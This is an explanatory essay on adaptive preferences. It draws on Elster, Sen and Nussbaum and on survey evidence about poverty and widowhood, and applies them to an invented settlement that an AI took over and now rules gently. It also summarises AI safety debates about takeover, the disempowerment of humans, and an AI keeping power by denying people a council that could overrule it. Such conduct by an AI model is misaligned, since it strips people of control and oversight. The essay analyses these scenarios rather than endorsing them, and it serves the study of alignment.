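# Adaptive preferences of disempowered humans and AI kindness on their own terms

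## What are adaptive preferences?

An adaptive preference is a want that has adjusted to a lack of options. People who cannot have something often come to want it less or not at all, and may end up content with what is left. The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster gave the phenomenon its usual name in the early 1980s. Around the same time, the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used it as part of his argument against measuring how well people live by how satisfied they are. They meant somewhat different things by it, but both worried about taking what people want at face value when deciding what to do for them.

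In an invented case, an AI took power over a settlement of a few thousand people a generation ago. It rules them gently. It grows their food, treats their illnesses and keeps them entertained, and it decides everything that a town council or court used to decide. Only the older residents remember electing a council. Every year the AI asks people what they would like. Most ask for better gardens and more music, and a few ask for a say in how the place is run. The AI sincerely wants to give people what they want, so it builds the gardens that most of them asked for.

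These people are disempowered, meaning that they no longer have a real say over their living conditions, however comfortable those are. The AI is their benefactor, the party with the power to help, a role that an aid agency or a state can also fill. It knows their present wants, meaning whatever they now say or show they want, but not how they came to want gardens and not votes. Several different histories would produce the same answers.

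### Preference, choice and satisfaction

A preference is a ranking of options, including ones that aren't available. Someone can prefer music to silence whether or not she can have either. Choosing is an act, and she can only choose from the options she has. If a resident chooses to spend her afternoons growing roses when she had no opportunity to sit on a council, we can't tell from her choice which of the two she would prefer.

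Even when people have every option available, their choices are an uncertain guide to what is good for them. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, points out that people act for national pride, the glory of a football team or the benefit of a great aunt, and that the effect on their own well-being may be quite secondary.

"Satisfaction" can mean that a preference is fulfilled or that a person feels satisfied, and the two are easily confused. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* gives the standard philosophical definition of the first: a person's preference that something be so is satisfied if and only if it is so. She need not feel anything, or even find out. If a woman wants her emigrant brother to prosper, her preference is satisfied when he prospers, even if she never hears of it. A person can also feel satisfied without getting what she prefers. Sen sees nothing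 perplexing in a person's remarking that she still values something she lacks but has learned to be happy without it.

So if the AI concludes that its people are satisfied, it may have found that the world matches their preference rankings, or merely that they are in good spirits, which is much easier to find.

### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, Elster (1982) used the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. He used it to criticize utilitarianism, the family of moral theories that judge actions or policies by how much welfare they produce. If welfare means getting what one wants, then keeping the fox away from the grapes does not reduce his welfare, since he does not want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he will never get them, so his preference can hardly justify an arrangement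 that produced it. Elster asked more generally why people's wants should decide what a society ought to do if a process that shaped those wants had already closed off the choice.

Elster describes a process that starts with frustration. A person wants something and comes to believe that it is out of reach. Wanting a great many things that one cannot possibly achieve is, he writes, "very hard to live with", so something in her mind relieves the tension by moving the unavailable thing down her ranking. She does not decide on the change or notice it. Something like a drive produces it "behind my back", as Elster puts it. He compares this with what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the tendency to relieve the discomfort of clashing attitudes.

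He adds two symptoms. People whose preferences adapt usually come to think less of what they cannot have, rather than more of what they can. They also tend to overshoot and end up wanting less than they could get. For example, an older resident of the settlement who once campaigned hard for the council might now tell everyone that politics was only ever vanity and squabbling. She might also have stopped suggesting small changes to the park's opening hours, even though the AI would readily make them.

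Elster thinks that a small set of options leads to adaptation more easily than a large one. Even when the set is large, he would suspect adaptation in someone whose favourite available option is also her favourite of all the options that exist. This is true of most residents of the settlement, so he would suspect adaptation there even though they have many options.

The fable is an imperfect example of adaptive preference because the fox is mistaken about the grapes, which are not in fact sour, as Richard Holton remarks in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). A fox with an adaptive preference would lose his taste for grapes, which involves no mistake. Elster makes the same distinction between wishful thinking, in which a person misreads his situation, and adaptation, in which he revalues it. A man who misses a promotion may think wishfully by telling himself that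 his superiors fear his ability, or adapt by telling himself that the top job is not worth having. In practice, the two often occur together.

Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, suggests that in many of Elster's cases the old desire survives. The person has worked up a dislike of the unattainable thing and habitually dwells on its defects, but if it becomes available she drops the dislike and admits that she wanted it all along. That would explain why the preferences in Elster's examples reverse so quickly. If Breakey is right, the old campaigner might stop scorning politics as soon as a vote was really on offer.

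### Other ways of coming to want less

Many people want less than they once did, or less than others do, without any sour grapes. Elster spends much of his essay distinguishing these cases from adaptive preferences, because a benefactor who confused the two would misjudge those people.

People can deliberately train their desires, as Stoic and Buddhist teachers recommended. A resident might notice that her longing for the old council is making her miserable, understand why, and try to lose it. She acts on what philosophers call a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. Elster calls this character planning and does not object to it. He thinks it tends to make people value what they can have more highly, and that they can fit their desires to their circumstances without adjusting them more than they need to.

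The line between planning and adapting is harder to draw than this suggests. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three versions of it in Elster's writings and faults each of them. Elster calls adaptation "purely causal", but planning has causes too. He says adaptation is unconscious, but most people also come to want lunch unconsciously, and nobody thinks that makes the desire suspect. He says that drives shape adaptive preferences while higher-order desires shape planned ones. Colburn responds with Marilyn Friedman's case of a wife in an oppressive marriage who wants to have only obedient desires. This higher-order desire suppresses her reluctance to wash the dishes without her noticing. Colburn thinks a better account of autonomy can rescue the distinction, but ordinary life offers plenty of cases in between. Breakey mentions burning old photographs and telling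 oneself to "grow up", which take some awareness and will, but much less than a Stoic regimen does.

Preferences can also change through learning from experience. Elster discusses a farm labourer who prefers the countryside, moves to the city, and then prefers the city. He may have found out what city life is like, or merely got used to it. To tell which, Elster imagines sending him back. If he learned his preference, he should still prefer the city, but if he adapted, he should come to prefer the countryside again. Elster admits that the test is rough, since addictions can be irreversible too and a person can unlearn a preference by learning more. Still, it distinguishes between two residents who give the same answer to the AI's yearly question. A man who sat on the council for nine years, hated it, and would turn down a seat tomorrow has learned something about himself, while the old campaigner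 may only have lost hope. But the AI could not run the test without giving them both the option back.

Other people have never known the option they lack. A twenty-year-old resident who has never had a council isn't frustrated at being without one, so the process Elster describes has no pain to relieve. She may want little simply because she has never come across the idea of having more. Similarly, a woman raised in a village that has never had clean water or a school may not think of either as missing, because she has known no other way of living.

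Resignation can also be mistaken for contentment. Breakey describes people who learn from long experience that nothing they do improves their situation. They keep their desires but no longer treat them as a reason for anyone to act. A resigned resident writes "gardens" on the form even though she still wants a vote, so her preference has not adapted.

Two of Elster's other contrasts concern how people's options came to be narrowed. People sometimes restrict their own options because of what they already want, as when a couple marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. If the settlers had handed over the government because it bored them, their indifference would have come before the loss of the council. In the invented case, the AI took power and the indifference followed. Elster finds a parallel in the historian Paul Veyne's study of authority in Classical Antiquity, where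 subjects came to glorify their rulers after they had submitted, and their admiration did not explain the submission, let alone justify it.

Finally, adaptive preferences differ from preferences produced by manipulation. Elster argues that when subjects are content with little, their rulers need not have arranged it. Their contentment is convenient for the rulers, but it arises because it is good for the subjects themselves, who would find constant frustration psychologically intolerable. He also holds that rulers cannot produce such contentment by trying. That is an empirical claim about human rulers, based largely on ancient history, and it might not hold for a ruler with more precise ways of influencing people. Only the more modest claim matters for the settlement. The AI closed some options, and the residents' desires could have adapted to those that remained without the AI ever trying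 to shape them.

### Satisfaction as a measure of how people fare

Sen came to the subject from a problem in economics, how to judge who is well off. Much of economics and moral theory had relied on some notion of utility. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) gave the name welfarism to the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the utilities of the people in it. In the 1985 lectures, he distinguished utility as pleasure, as the fulfilment of desire, and as choice. For each, one can ask whether it is itself what is valuable in a life or a good way to value other things.

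Sen questions pleasure as a standard of well-being by asking his audience to consider a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen finds it very hard to believe that this man is doing well just because he is happy. He grants that happiness is valuable, but says it cannot be the only thing that is. Nor can happiness be used to measure the value of other things. Being happy is not an act of valuing, since a person can be cheerful without the thing she values most.

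Sen thinks people desire things because they value them, and not the reverse. "I desire it because I value it" makes sense, but "I value it because I desire it" is a strange answer. So although desire looks like a more promising measure of well-being, it depends on a prior judgment of value. Circumstances also affect how strongly people desire things. Sen says the downtrodden lack the courage to desire what luckier people desire "with easy confidence", so the absence of a desire may show only "an absence of hope, and a fear of inevitable disappointment". His famous examples are the "battered slave, the broken unemployed, the hopeless destitute, the tamed housewife". Such people may manage to desire little and get it. Treating this as success, on the same scale as the fulfilled desires of the confident, would count in favor of the conditions that broke them.

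Choice has most of these problems too, because it partly reflects desire. Observing choices also gives no way to compare one person's welfare with another's, because each person makes only her own choices.

Sen accepts that desires are, in some contexts, evidence of what people value, and that happiness is one good among several. But he objects that hardship can distort both. Ingrid Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes his best-known statement of this objection, from another 1985 work: someone who is ill-fed, unsheltered and ill can still rank high in happiness after learning to have "realistic" desires and to take pleasure in small mercies.

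Reported satisfaction can also make people's circumstances look worse than they are. Elster cites *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study of US servicemen, which found more frustration about promotion in the branches where the chances of promotion were good. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that high mobility bred excessive hopes. Elster suggests another explanation, that frequent promotion freed the men from adapting to their position and so let them feel frustrated by it. On either explanation, the branches with better chances of promotion would have scored lower on a survey of contentment. How often adaptation hides deprivation is a separate empirical question, and Robeyns herself warns against seeing adaptation where there is none.

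Sen instead looks directly at a person's life, using the concepts of functionings and capabilities. A functioning is something a person actually is or does, and a capability is her real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not she uses it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains them with a bicycle. The bicycle is a resource, and riding it to work is a functioning. Suppose a woman could cycle, walk or take the bus to work, and takes the bus. She still has the capability to cycle, and having that option makes her life freer. Her neighbour owns the same model but has no legs, so owning it doesn't give him the capability to ride it. Even if he enjoys having the bicycle, he still lacks transport, and his enjoyment isn't evidence that he doesn't want any.

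Everyone in the settlement has the functionings of being well nourished and being healthy, but not that of taking part in government. A citizen of a democracy who never bothers to vote also lacks that functioning, but she has the capability for it because she could vote next time. The settlers lack the capability too. People disagree about whether settlers this comfortable are worse off without it.

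### A process and a gap

Robeyns distinguishes Elster's idea of adaptive preferences from Sen's, though the two are often cited together as if they were the same. Elster's idea concerns only how a want came about and doesn't appeal to any objective idea of well-being. Capability theorists, by contrast, usually worry that deprived people report doing better than their circumstances warrant.

Either can occur without the other. The man who decides that the top job is not worth having has sour grapes, but he may go on to lead an excellent life, and nothing about his condition is hidden. The woman who has never known clean water or a school is badly off, but she has no thwarted desire to get over. Sen's satisfied victim of propaganda doesn't fit Elster's sense either, because other people shaped his desires. In the settlement, the old campaigner probably fits Elster's sense. The twenty-year-old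 resident does not, and she fits Sen's only if living without a say is a bad condition.

That "if" matters a great deal. Sen's examples are hunger, illness, beatings and destitution, which few people need a theory to recognize as wrong. The AI has abolished all of these. The residents still have no say, but when asked, they mostly say they don't mind.

The two notions therefore require different evidence. To apply Elster's, the AI would have to know how each want was formed, and he admits that direct evidence of this is usually unavailable. Even knowing that a want had a bad history would not settle whether it is less worth satisfying. To apply Sen's, the AI would need a measure of how people are faring that does not depend on their own reports. The philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Serene Khader build such a measure into their definitions of adaptive preferences, which depend partly on what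 is good for people.

Any benefactor in the AI's position faces two questions. Does deferring to people's current wants respect them, when its own rule may have led them to want less? And can it correct for what they have stopped wanting without imposing an outside standard of what a human life should contain?

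## What would it mean for an AI to be kind to humans on their own terms?

Kindness to people on their own terms means helping them by their standards rather than the benefactor's. In 2023 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued about whether a powerful AI might show humans a very small amount of this kindness. Christiano helped develop the technique of training AI models on human feedback, and Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI. They were mainly concerned with whether an AI that took power would kill everyone. To settle that, they had to say what it means to give weaker creatures what they want, and they disagreed about the answer.

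The argument began in the comments under Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Soares wrote there that he would be glad of a future full of strange minds having their own strange sort of fun. Humans have selfish desires, such as a taste for vanilla ice cream, and broad ones, such as the wish that alien minds get the alien things they want. Soares thinks the broad desires are just as particular to us as the taste for ice cream, so an AI would not acquire them merely by being intelligent. Our goodwill toward another creature, such as an ant queen, also does not make it care about us.

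### A very small share

Christiano accepted that such values do not arise automatically. He objected to a stronger claim that he thought Soares was implying, that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* reprints the discussion that followed. Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist, and measured it by the share of its resources an agent would devote to helping them get what they want. He had tiny shares in mind, enough for a trivial effort to help a weaker species but not for a big sacrifice.

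Christiano's evidence was human behavior. People kill cows when it serves another purpose, but they also care a little about the actual cows getting what they actually want. He thinks humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of weak agents, and he found it odd to be confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. He argued that a mind with many messy preferences has many chances to include a kind one, and that so little kindness uses too few resources for selection to remove it. AI systems also learn by imitating humans, in a setting where kindness to humans is rewarded. He found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, and long training on tasks where kindness is a serious liability would eventually eliminate it.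 He also thought that an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

An AI might need to give up only a tiny share of its resources to keep humans alive. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, losing it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He thinks there is around a 70% chance that AIs would have some small motive to spare people and that it would be enough to stop the expansion from killing them. This includes motives that come from trading with other powerful parties. A commenter under the post, who shared many of his intuitions, put the chance of the AIs caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. These are guesses about systems that nobody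 has built, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort.

He adds that the survivors would still be disempowered. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov considers this future likely. He expects AIs with even a slight regard for human welfare could give people a very good quality of life while keeping nearly everything else for themselves. The invented settlement is a small-scale example of that future.

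### Many ways to satisfy a preference

Soares agreed that if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to fulfill people's preferences "in precisely the right way", people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thought the word "kindness" carried too many unwanted associations, so he used "pseudokindness" for what Christiano had described, in which an AI uses some small share of its resources to satisfy the preferences of weaker agents. Soares considered pseudokindness underdefined, and expected that many ways of defining it would turn out badly for humans.

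An AI could act on people's wishes, their stated preferences, their revealed preferences (the wants their choices suggest), or their extrapolated wants (what they would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer). If it granted wishes, only the most careful people would use theirs in ways that left them alive and well. The resigned resident of the settlement still wants a vote, as her evenings spent rereading the old council's minutes suggest, but she writes "gardens" on the yearly form. On a bad day she might wish that the AI would switch itself off, which could leave the settlement without food. No one knows what she would want after years of informed reflection. An AI could act on any of these four things and describe itself as giving her what she wants.

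Soares also asked what a pseudokind AI would do if it met a baby: "Does it have the baby age?" A baby wants milk, warmth and company. It doesn't want to learn to read or leave home, or to become someone who wants those things. An AI that served only the baby's present wants would have no reason to let it grow up, and might have some reason to prevent it, since growing up is often frustrating. Parents also look after the person the baby will become, which goes beyond anything the baby could tell them.

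*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book by Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, extends the list. An AI might build people a small world and fulfil all their apparent preferences, including the spiteful ones they would have outgrown. It might govern by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much people chafed. Or it might let people change but steer them into becoming something it liked better. The supplement offers these as illustrations, not forecasts. The last two make it hard to set a simple rule for whether an AI should follow people's earlier or later preferences, because the earlier ones leave out what people have since learned and the later ones may result from the AI's own influence.

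Soares also doubted that humans are pseudokind. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if he could instead spend the money on satisfying them in a way that led the fish to ascend and learn "the meaning of friendship". He guessed that humans who met a young alien civilization would likewise teach it about friendship rather than fulfil its desires. On this view, human kindness comes mixed with a wish to improve its recipients. If so, Christiano's one known example does not show kindness on the recipients' own terms.

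Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were arguing, doubted that a mind would keep the idea if it thought about it hard enough. He expects a much smarter mind to see "agent", "existing" and "preferences" as confused concepts, much as modern people see sky gods. Greenblatt replied that most humans or aliens would still, on reflection, want to preserve creatures that preferred not to die. That seems right about humans, but Habryka was worried about minds that may reflect quite differently.

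### Asking the beneficiaries

Christiano took Soares to imply that if the fish could see the future humans would make for them, they would find it as objectionable as murder. He thought this misdescribed how ordinary people help, because people try something else when the creatures they are trying to help really dislike it. He allowed that some unreflective utilitarians might press on, but thought most people would "consult the beneficiaries, observe they don't want to be murdered", and leave them alive.

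I will call this the consultation test. The benefactor proposes some help, finds out whether the beneficiaries dislike it, and changes its plans if they do. The test requires no theory of the good life, only that the beneficiaries can communicate and have preferences about as coherent as human ones.

*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023) describes a psychology that would make someone apply the test willingly. In its account, a kind person mentally simulates what someone else wants and takes pleasure in that person getting it in the way they would like. Its example is a friend who collects ball-jointed dolls. The narrator has no interest in dolls but enjoys the thought of her collecting them. If she lost interest, he would like to know, so that he could adjust to the change and fulfil her preferences better. The essay acknowledges that people make exceptions, such as overriding a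 young child's wishes because they expect the child to be grateful later.

Soares answered that he was picturing creatures with rather inconsistent preferences, not creatures who disliked the help. They would "endorse each step of the chain" and end up somewhere they would not have endorsed if someone had worked out their extrapolated wants at the start. Suppose a widower in the settlement asks the AI to dull his grief. With the grief gone, his worry about his daughter feels out of proportion, so he has that dulled as well. Several requests later he is calm, sleeps well and no longer visits her. He approved of every change at the time and approves of the result, though it would have appalled him before the first request. Consulting him at each step does not catch this, because the previous change has already altered him by the time he answers.

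Christiano replied that they were discussing the narrower question of whether an attempt to help would end in an outcome the creatures considered as bad as death. He wrote that respecting someone's preferences often involves ideas like autonomy and self-determination, and that one need not go all the way to extrapolated wants to avoid killing everyone. Soares suspected that much of their disagreement was about what it takes to help someone in an "intuitively-reasonable" manner. He thought it easy to wreck people by fulfilling their preferences if you "give humans power before you give them wisdom". Many teenagers, he said, have foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they could. But he raised his probability that an AI would keep people around and warp them in a direction it preferred, though only to "at least 1 in 1000".

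Christiano has the stronger argument on the narrow question. If a benefactor cares at all about what people want, "please don't kill us" is about as easy to interpret as a preference can be. But Soares's chain remains a problem for anyone who hopes that consulting people at every step will lead to a good outcome, because an AI could pass Christiano's test every day for a century and still leave people in a situation they would once have dreaded.

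### Leaving people alone

If helping is so hazardous, a kind AI might do very little of it. A commenter under Soares's post asked whether the worst case was simply leaving the aliens alone, since someone afraid of wrecking an alien's preferences could decline to give it any power or wisdom. The commenter also thought that one can care about how another creature would want to reflect, just as one can about its other preferences. Doing right by a person means doing what that person would mean by "doing right by me".

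In the reprinted thread, Nesov defines the idea more exactly, describing pseudokindness as strict non-intervention, to a "zeroth approximation". The AI treats people and their surroundings as one closed system, sets aside some computing power for it, and lets it run. He thinks it is wrong to start from the language of preferences, because it encourages a benefactor to look for ways to intervene. He would rather ask which outside influences can reach people without corrupting them, and look for acceptable options to offer that avoid manipulation.

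Non-intervention avoids Soares's chain because the AI grants no wishes, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nesov points out that a closed system can also fail from within, as humans might by building a dangerous AI of their own. The supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book describes a scenario in which an AI puts digitized humans in a simulated world and leaves them alone, and the first to master that world become its permanent dictators.

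The proposal is also much easier to follow before taking power than after. A generation ago, the AI could have left the settlement alone by staying out of it. Now it grows the food and treats the sick, and perhaps nobody under forty has ever run a clinic, so walking away would be a drastic intervention. Carrying on would be one too, since the AI would still be deciding everything that the council used to decide. To leave people alone, it would have to choose which version of their lives to leave alone: the present one, the one before it arrived, or the one they would have had by now without it. Leaving their present wants unchanged would mean keeping wants that a generation of its rule may have shaped.

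### A loss that people no longer mind

The consultation test works only if people dislike what is bad for them. Someone whose preferences have adapted to a loss no longer dislikes it, so the test cannot detect that loss.

If the AI had asked the settlers before abolishing the council, most would have objected, and an AI that applied the test would have stopped. But suppose it took power first and began consulting people later. It asks the old campaigner and the twenty-year-old whether they would like a council, and both sincerely say no. Most of their neighbours answer similarly, so the AI changes nothing. It has not lied to anyone or misread their answers.

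This differs from Soares's chain, in which the widower agreed to every step and the trouble lay in where the steps led. The settlement's residents never agreed to lose the council, and they became content only afterwards. Better questions would not solve the problem either. A patient interviewer might learn that the resigned resident still wants a vote, but the old campaigner no longer has that desire, unless Breakey is right that such desires often survive beneath the contentment and return when the option does.

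The usual safeguard against tampering also doesn't protect against adaptation. When Greenblatt counts deaths from a takeover, he includes cases where an AI modifies people without their informed consent so that they have wildly different preferences, such as by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it. In the settlement, the AI only removed an option, and the residents' preferences then adapted on their own. The residents may approve of the AI nearly as warmly as people with rewired brains would, but Greenblatt's definition does not cover them.

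The friend with the dolls shows how an admirable trait can go wrong here. Imagine that her landlord threw out her collection ten years ago, and that she grieved for a while and then lost interest in dolls. Now he wants very much to be kind, so he asks what she likes, learns that she no longer cares for dolls, and brings her orchids. We would call this considerate if he were a stranger. It is odd coming from him because she lost interest in dolls after he threw hers out, and he can't learn that by asking her what she likes now.

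The wants that people in the settlement lose would also tend to be the ones that take many resources to satisfy. A pseudokind AI uses only a small share of its resources on people, so it provides things that take little from that share, such as food, medicine and music. A reply under Nesov's essay argues that permanent disempowerment differs from other ills because fixing it would take resources that matter even to a superintelligence. Nesov has shares of galaxies in mind, but something similar holds on a small scale. The AI would give up almost nothing by letting a council set the park's opening hours, but it might lose a great deal to a council that could overrule it, so people will not get a council with that power. Since people adapt to whatever they cannot have, their wants would shrink towards what the AI was already willing to provide. The AI would then look kinder every year without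 using any more resources on them. This also gives it a motive to believe that they are content, and if it bases each year's options on the previous year's wants, each loss could lead to further losses.

Christiano might reply that ordinary kindness includes respect for autonomy and self-determination, so a kind AI would have kept the council. Perhaps it would, but it would need a reason. If its reason is that people ask for a council, it loses that reason when they stop asking. If it would keep the council open whatever anyone said, it is acting on a view about what people need that they may no longer share, which begins to resemble teaching the fish about friendship. It might instead defer to what the settlers wanted before it came. That works for the old campaigner, who once wanted those things herself, but her grandchildren never did. Governing them by what she used to want is uncomfortably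 like governing humanity forever by the values of the 2020s.

Among humans, the people being consulted have usually had some power to enforce their wishes. A commenter below the reprinted exchange argues that people learned to care for each other well because generations of victims of bad care pushed back, and because those receiving care could make caregivers comply with their wishes. The settlers have no such power over the AI. Giving them that power would not be enough to revive this process, because people push back only against what they mind.

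Consultation works well for the purpose Christiano gave it, which was never to cure adaptation. An AI that consulted people honestly would not kill those who wanted to live, digitize them against their will, or remake them according to a theory they found repellent, which were the outcomes he and Soares were mostly arguing about. Consultation would also rule out most of the clever schemes that benefactors devise, because people usually hate them from the start. And it protects anything people still have. If the AI now planned to close the schools, people would object at once.

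Asking people what they want can also reveal a past loss, as long as somebody still minds it. A few residents still ask for a say in how the place is run. An AI that followed the majority would build another garden, but Christiano's idea doesn't require that. The AI could take those few requests as a reason to find out why more people don't make them. If losing a say in their own lives bothers people for decades, and they raise their children to be bothered by it, the complaint will keep appearing on the yearly form. If most of them get over it within a few years, the AI has only a short time in which asking them will reveal what they lost.

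## How far do people actually adapt to losing options and control?

People get over some losses within a few years and others hardly at all. No population has lived through a takeover like the settlement's, so the nearest evidence comes from people who lost a spouse, grew up with little, fell into poverty or handed some of their decisions to a chatbot. The findings can look contradictory, partly because researchers have measured different things. Indian widows surveyed after a famine hardly complained about their health, while Germans who fell below the poverty line stayed dissatisfied for as long as they were poor.

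### Satisfaction, aspiration and choice

Satisfaction is how well people think their life is going, or some part of it such as their health. Aspiration is what they hope for or aim at. Choice is what they do with the options they have.

Losing an option can affect one of these and not the others. Suppose a woman who used to sit on the settlement's council rated her life at eight out of ten before the takeover, dropped to five, and three years later was back at eight. Her satisfaction has recovered, but she may want her seat back as much as ever. The old campaigner, however, has lost the aspiration. If the AI reopened the council tomorrow, her granddaughter might think it an excellent idea and still not stand for it, because nobody her age has ever done so. A survey of life satisfaction would not measure the campaigner's lost aspiration or her granddaughter's reluctance.

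Adaptation is a change over time, so the best way to detect it is to interview the same people repeatedly. *One man's rags are another man's riches* (Tania Burchardt, 2004) uses ten years of such interviews from the British Household Panel Survey to study how people adapt to their own past experience. Comparing two groups at a single moment is cheaper, but any other difference between the groups might explain the result.

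### Satisfaction after a loss

Sen's claim that deprived people may report too little unhappiness relies partly on a comparison of widows and widowers. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people's health near Calcutta in 1944, a year after famine had struck Bengal. Nussbaum reports in *Women and Human Development* that 45.6% of the widowers ranked their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows. None of the widows chose "indifferent", which Sen regards as the more subjective answer. Yet widows in India tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition. Sen concluded that quiet acceptance of deprivation had reduced the dissatisfaction they reported.

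The gap is enormous, but quiet acceptance is only one possible explanation. Nussbaum suggests that the widowers may account for part of it, since men who are used to being looked after may feel unusually discontented after their wives die. The widows may also have understood the question differently. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) reports the common observation that a typical rural Indian woman would not understand a question about her personal welfare, or would answer it by describing how her family was doing. He adds that this varies and can change quickly when women take paid work or get involved in politics. A widow who answered for her family, or who thought it improper to complain to an official, would have given the same answer as one who had come to expect little. Nussbaum also supports the contrast by pointing to how widows generally fare, which doesn't show how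 ill these particular women were.

Later Indian surveys do not show the same pattern. *Morbidity Patterns and Health Care Seeking Behavior among Older Widows in India* (Agrawal and Keshri, 2014) reports that, in a national survey from 2004, illness was 13% more prevalent among older widows than among older widowers. Indian widows therefore do not always report less illness than widowers, but the later survey can't show that the widows of 1944 were well, because it covered different people and counted illnesses instead of asking for a general rating.

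People can also underreport illness without being resigned to it. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's reports of their health with their diagnostic test results and found that the reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. A man who feels fine and has never had his blood pressure measured may report good health because he doesn't know he has hypertension, not because he has adapted to it.

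Evidence that equally ill people rate their health differently would support Sen more strongly. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, looked for such differences in a 1995–96 survey that recorded both self-rated health and more objective signs of disability and illness. They found that the region a woman lived in generally affected how she perceived her health. This fits the idea that people judge their health by what they have learned to expect, although regional differences may have causes other than deprivation.

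Researchers can avoid many of these problems by returning to the same people every year. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, used such a survey to find out whether people get used to being poor. It covered almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012, for an average of just over eight years each. Interviewers asked them how satisfied they were with their life, all things considered, on a scale from 0 to 10. The economists counted people as poor if their household's income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median. People were poor in about 12% of the yearly observations.

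In simplified form, their model was:

*satisfaction = personal baseline + year + other circumstances + poverty + error*

The personal baseline includes everything about a person that stays the same, including any tendency to give high or low scores. The model therefore estimates the effect of poverty by comparing a person's years in poverty with that same person's other years, rather than by comparing different people.

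People just under the poverty line rated their lives 0.138 points lower than when they were not poor, a drop about as large as the rise that comes with marriage. The economists estimated that satisfaction falls further as poverty deepens, by 0.429 times the fraction by which household income falls short of the poverty line. For someone living on half the poverty-line income, the total drop is 0.138 + 0.5 × 0.429, or about 0.35 points, roughly what people lose when they separate from a spouse.

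If people adapt to poverty, this drop should shrink over time. Clark and colleagues estimated the drop separately for each year of poverty, up to five years or more, using 8,115 spells of poverty whose beginning they could observe. It stayed at around 0.2 to 0.3 points throughout. They found a significant recovery only among women who had been poor for at least five years, and fewer than 300 of about 4,600 spells among women lasted that long. The recovery came from women who were 60 or older when they became poor, and may reflect recovery from widowhood.

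The economists also checked whether this result was misleading. Allowing for the depth of poverty made no difference, so they found no sign that people were adapting but also getting poorer. Excluding shorter spells produced the same flat line, which suggests the cause was not resilient people escaping early and leaving the unhappiest behind. Unemployment did not explain the result either, although earlier researchers had found that people do not adapt to it. Fewer than a tenth of the spells began with unemployment, and satisfaction recovered more in those spells than in others, probably because some people found work while still poor.

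People adapt to many other changes, such as marriage and divorce. Clark and colleagues also report that Di Tella, Haisken-DeNew and MacCulloch, using the same German survey, found that people adapted completely to changes in income within four years, but not at all to changes in occupational status. That earlier work combined rises and falls in income, and few of the changes would have pushed anyone into poverty. When Clark and colleagues looked at falls alone, people did not seem to adapt while their income remained below its earlier level, even if they were not poor. Poverty lowered satisfaction about twice as much as other falls in income did.

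This is good evidence against a general rule that people become content with whatever they have, but weaker evidence against Sen, who was writing about long-standing deprivation. The economists had to see a spell of poverty begin to know how long it had lasted, so they left out spells already under way when a person entered the survey. That excluded the people most like Sen's examples. The Germans they studied had been better off before and were mostly poor for only a few years. They are more like the settlement's older residents than like anyone born after the takeover. If the older residents reacted to losing the council as these Germans did to losing income, they would still be unhappy about it.

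### What people hope for and what they choose

People can also have low aspirations without having lost anything. In the desert near Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, India, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They knew no other way of living, and before a government programme came to raise their awareness of their situation, they apparently felt no anger about it. They did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy, and they saw nothing wrong with having no electricity, teachers or bus services.

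After the programme, they were demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. They also protected their food from flies and washed more often. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered almost in chorus that they were cleaner now. They were happy with the improvements and would not have chosen to go back, although Nussbaum says their discontent had gone "way up". A benefactor who judged the programme by how much people complained would have concluded it had failed.

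The women's earlier contentment is harder to establish than their later protests. Nussbaum describes a conversation that took place after the programme had taught them to see their old life as unhealthy, and people often misremember how they used to feel. Without a similar village that had no programme, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the teaching and how much from the prospect of getting a water supply. The women might always have wanted clean water and seen no point in asking for it. Still, they came to demand things they had not demanded before, so whatever had kept them from asking wasn't permanent.

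Two other women in Nussbaum's book show how unevenly a person can adapt. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She always thought the abuse was painful and bad, but she regarded it as part of a woman's lot and did not know that her husband was violating her rights. At a brick kiln, Jayamma carried heavier loads than the men for less pay, with no chance of promotion, and did not complain or protest. She knew that this was how things were and, as Nussbaum puts it, "didn't waste time yearning for another way". From the outside, that could be adaptation or a sensible use of her energy.

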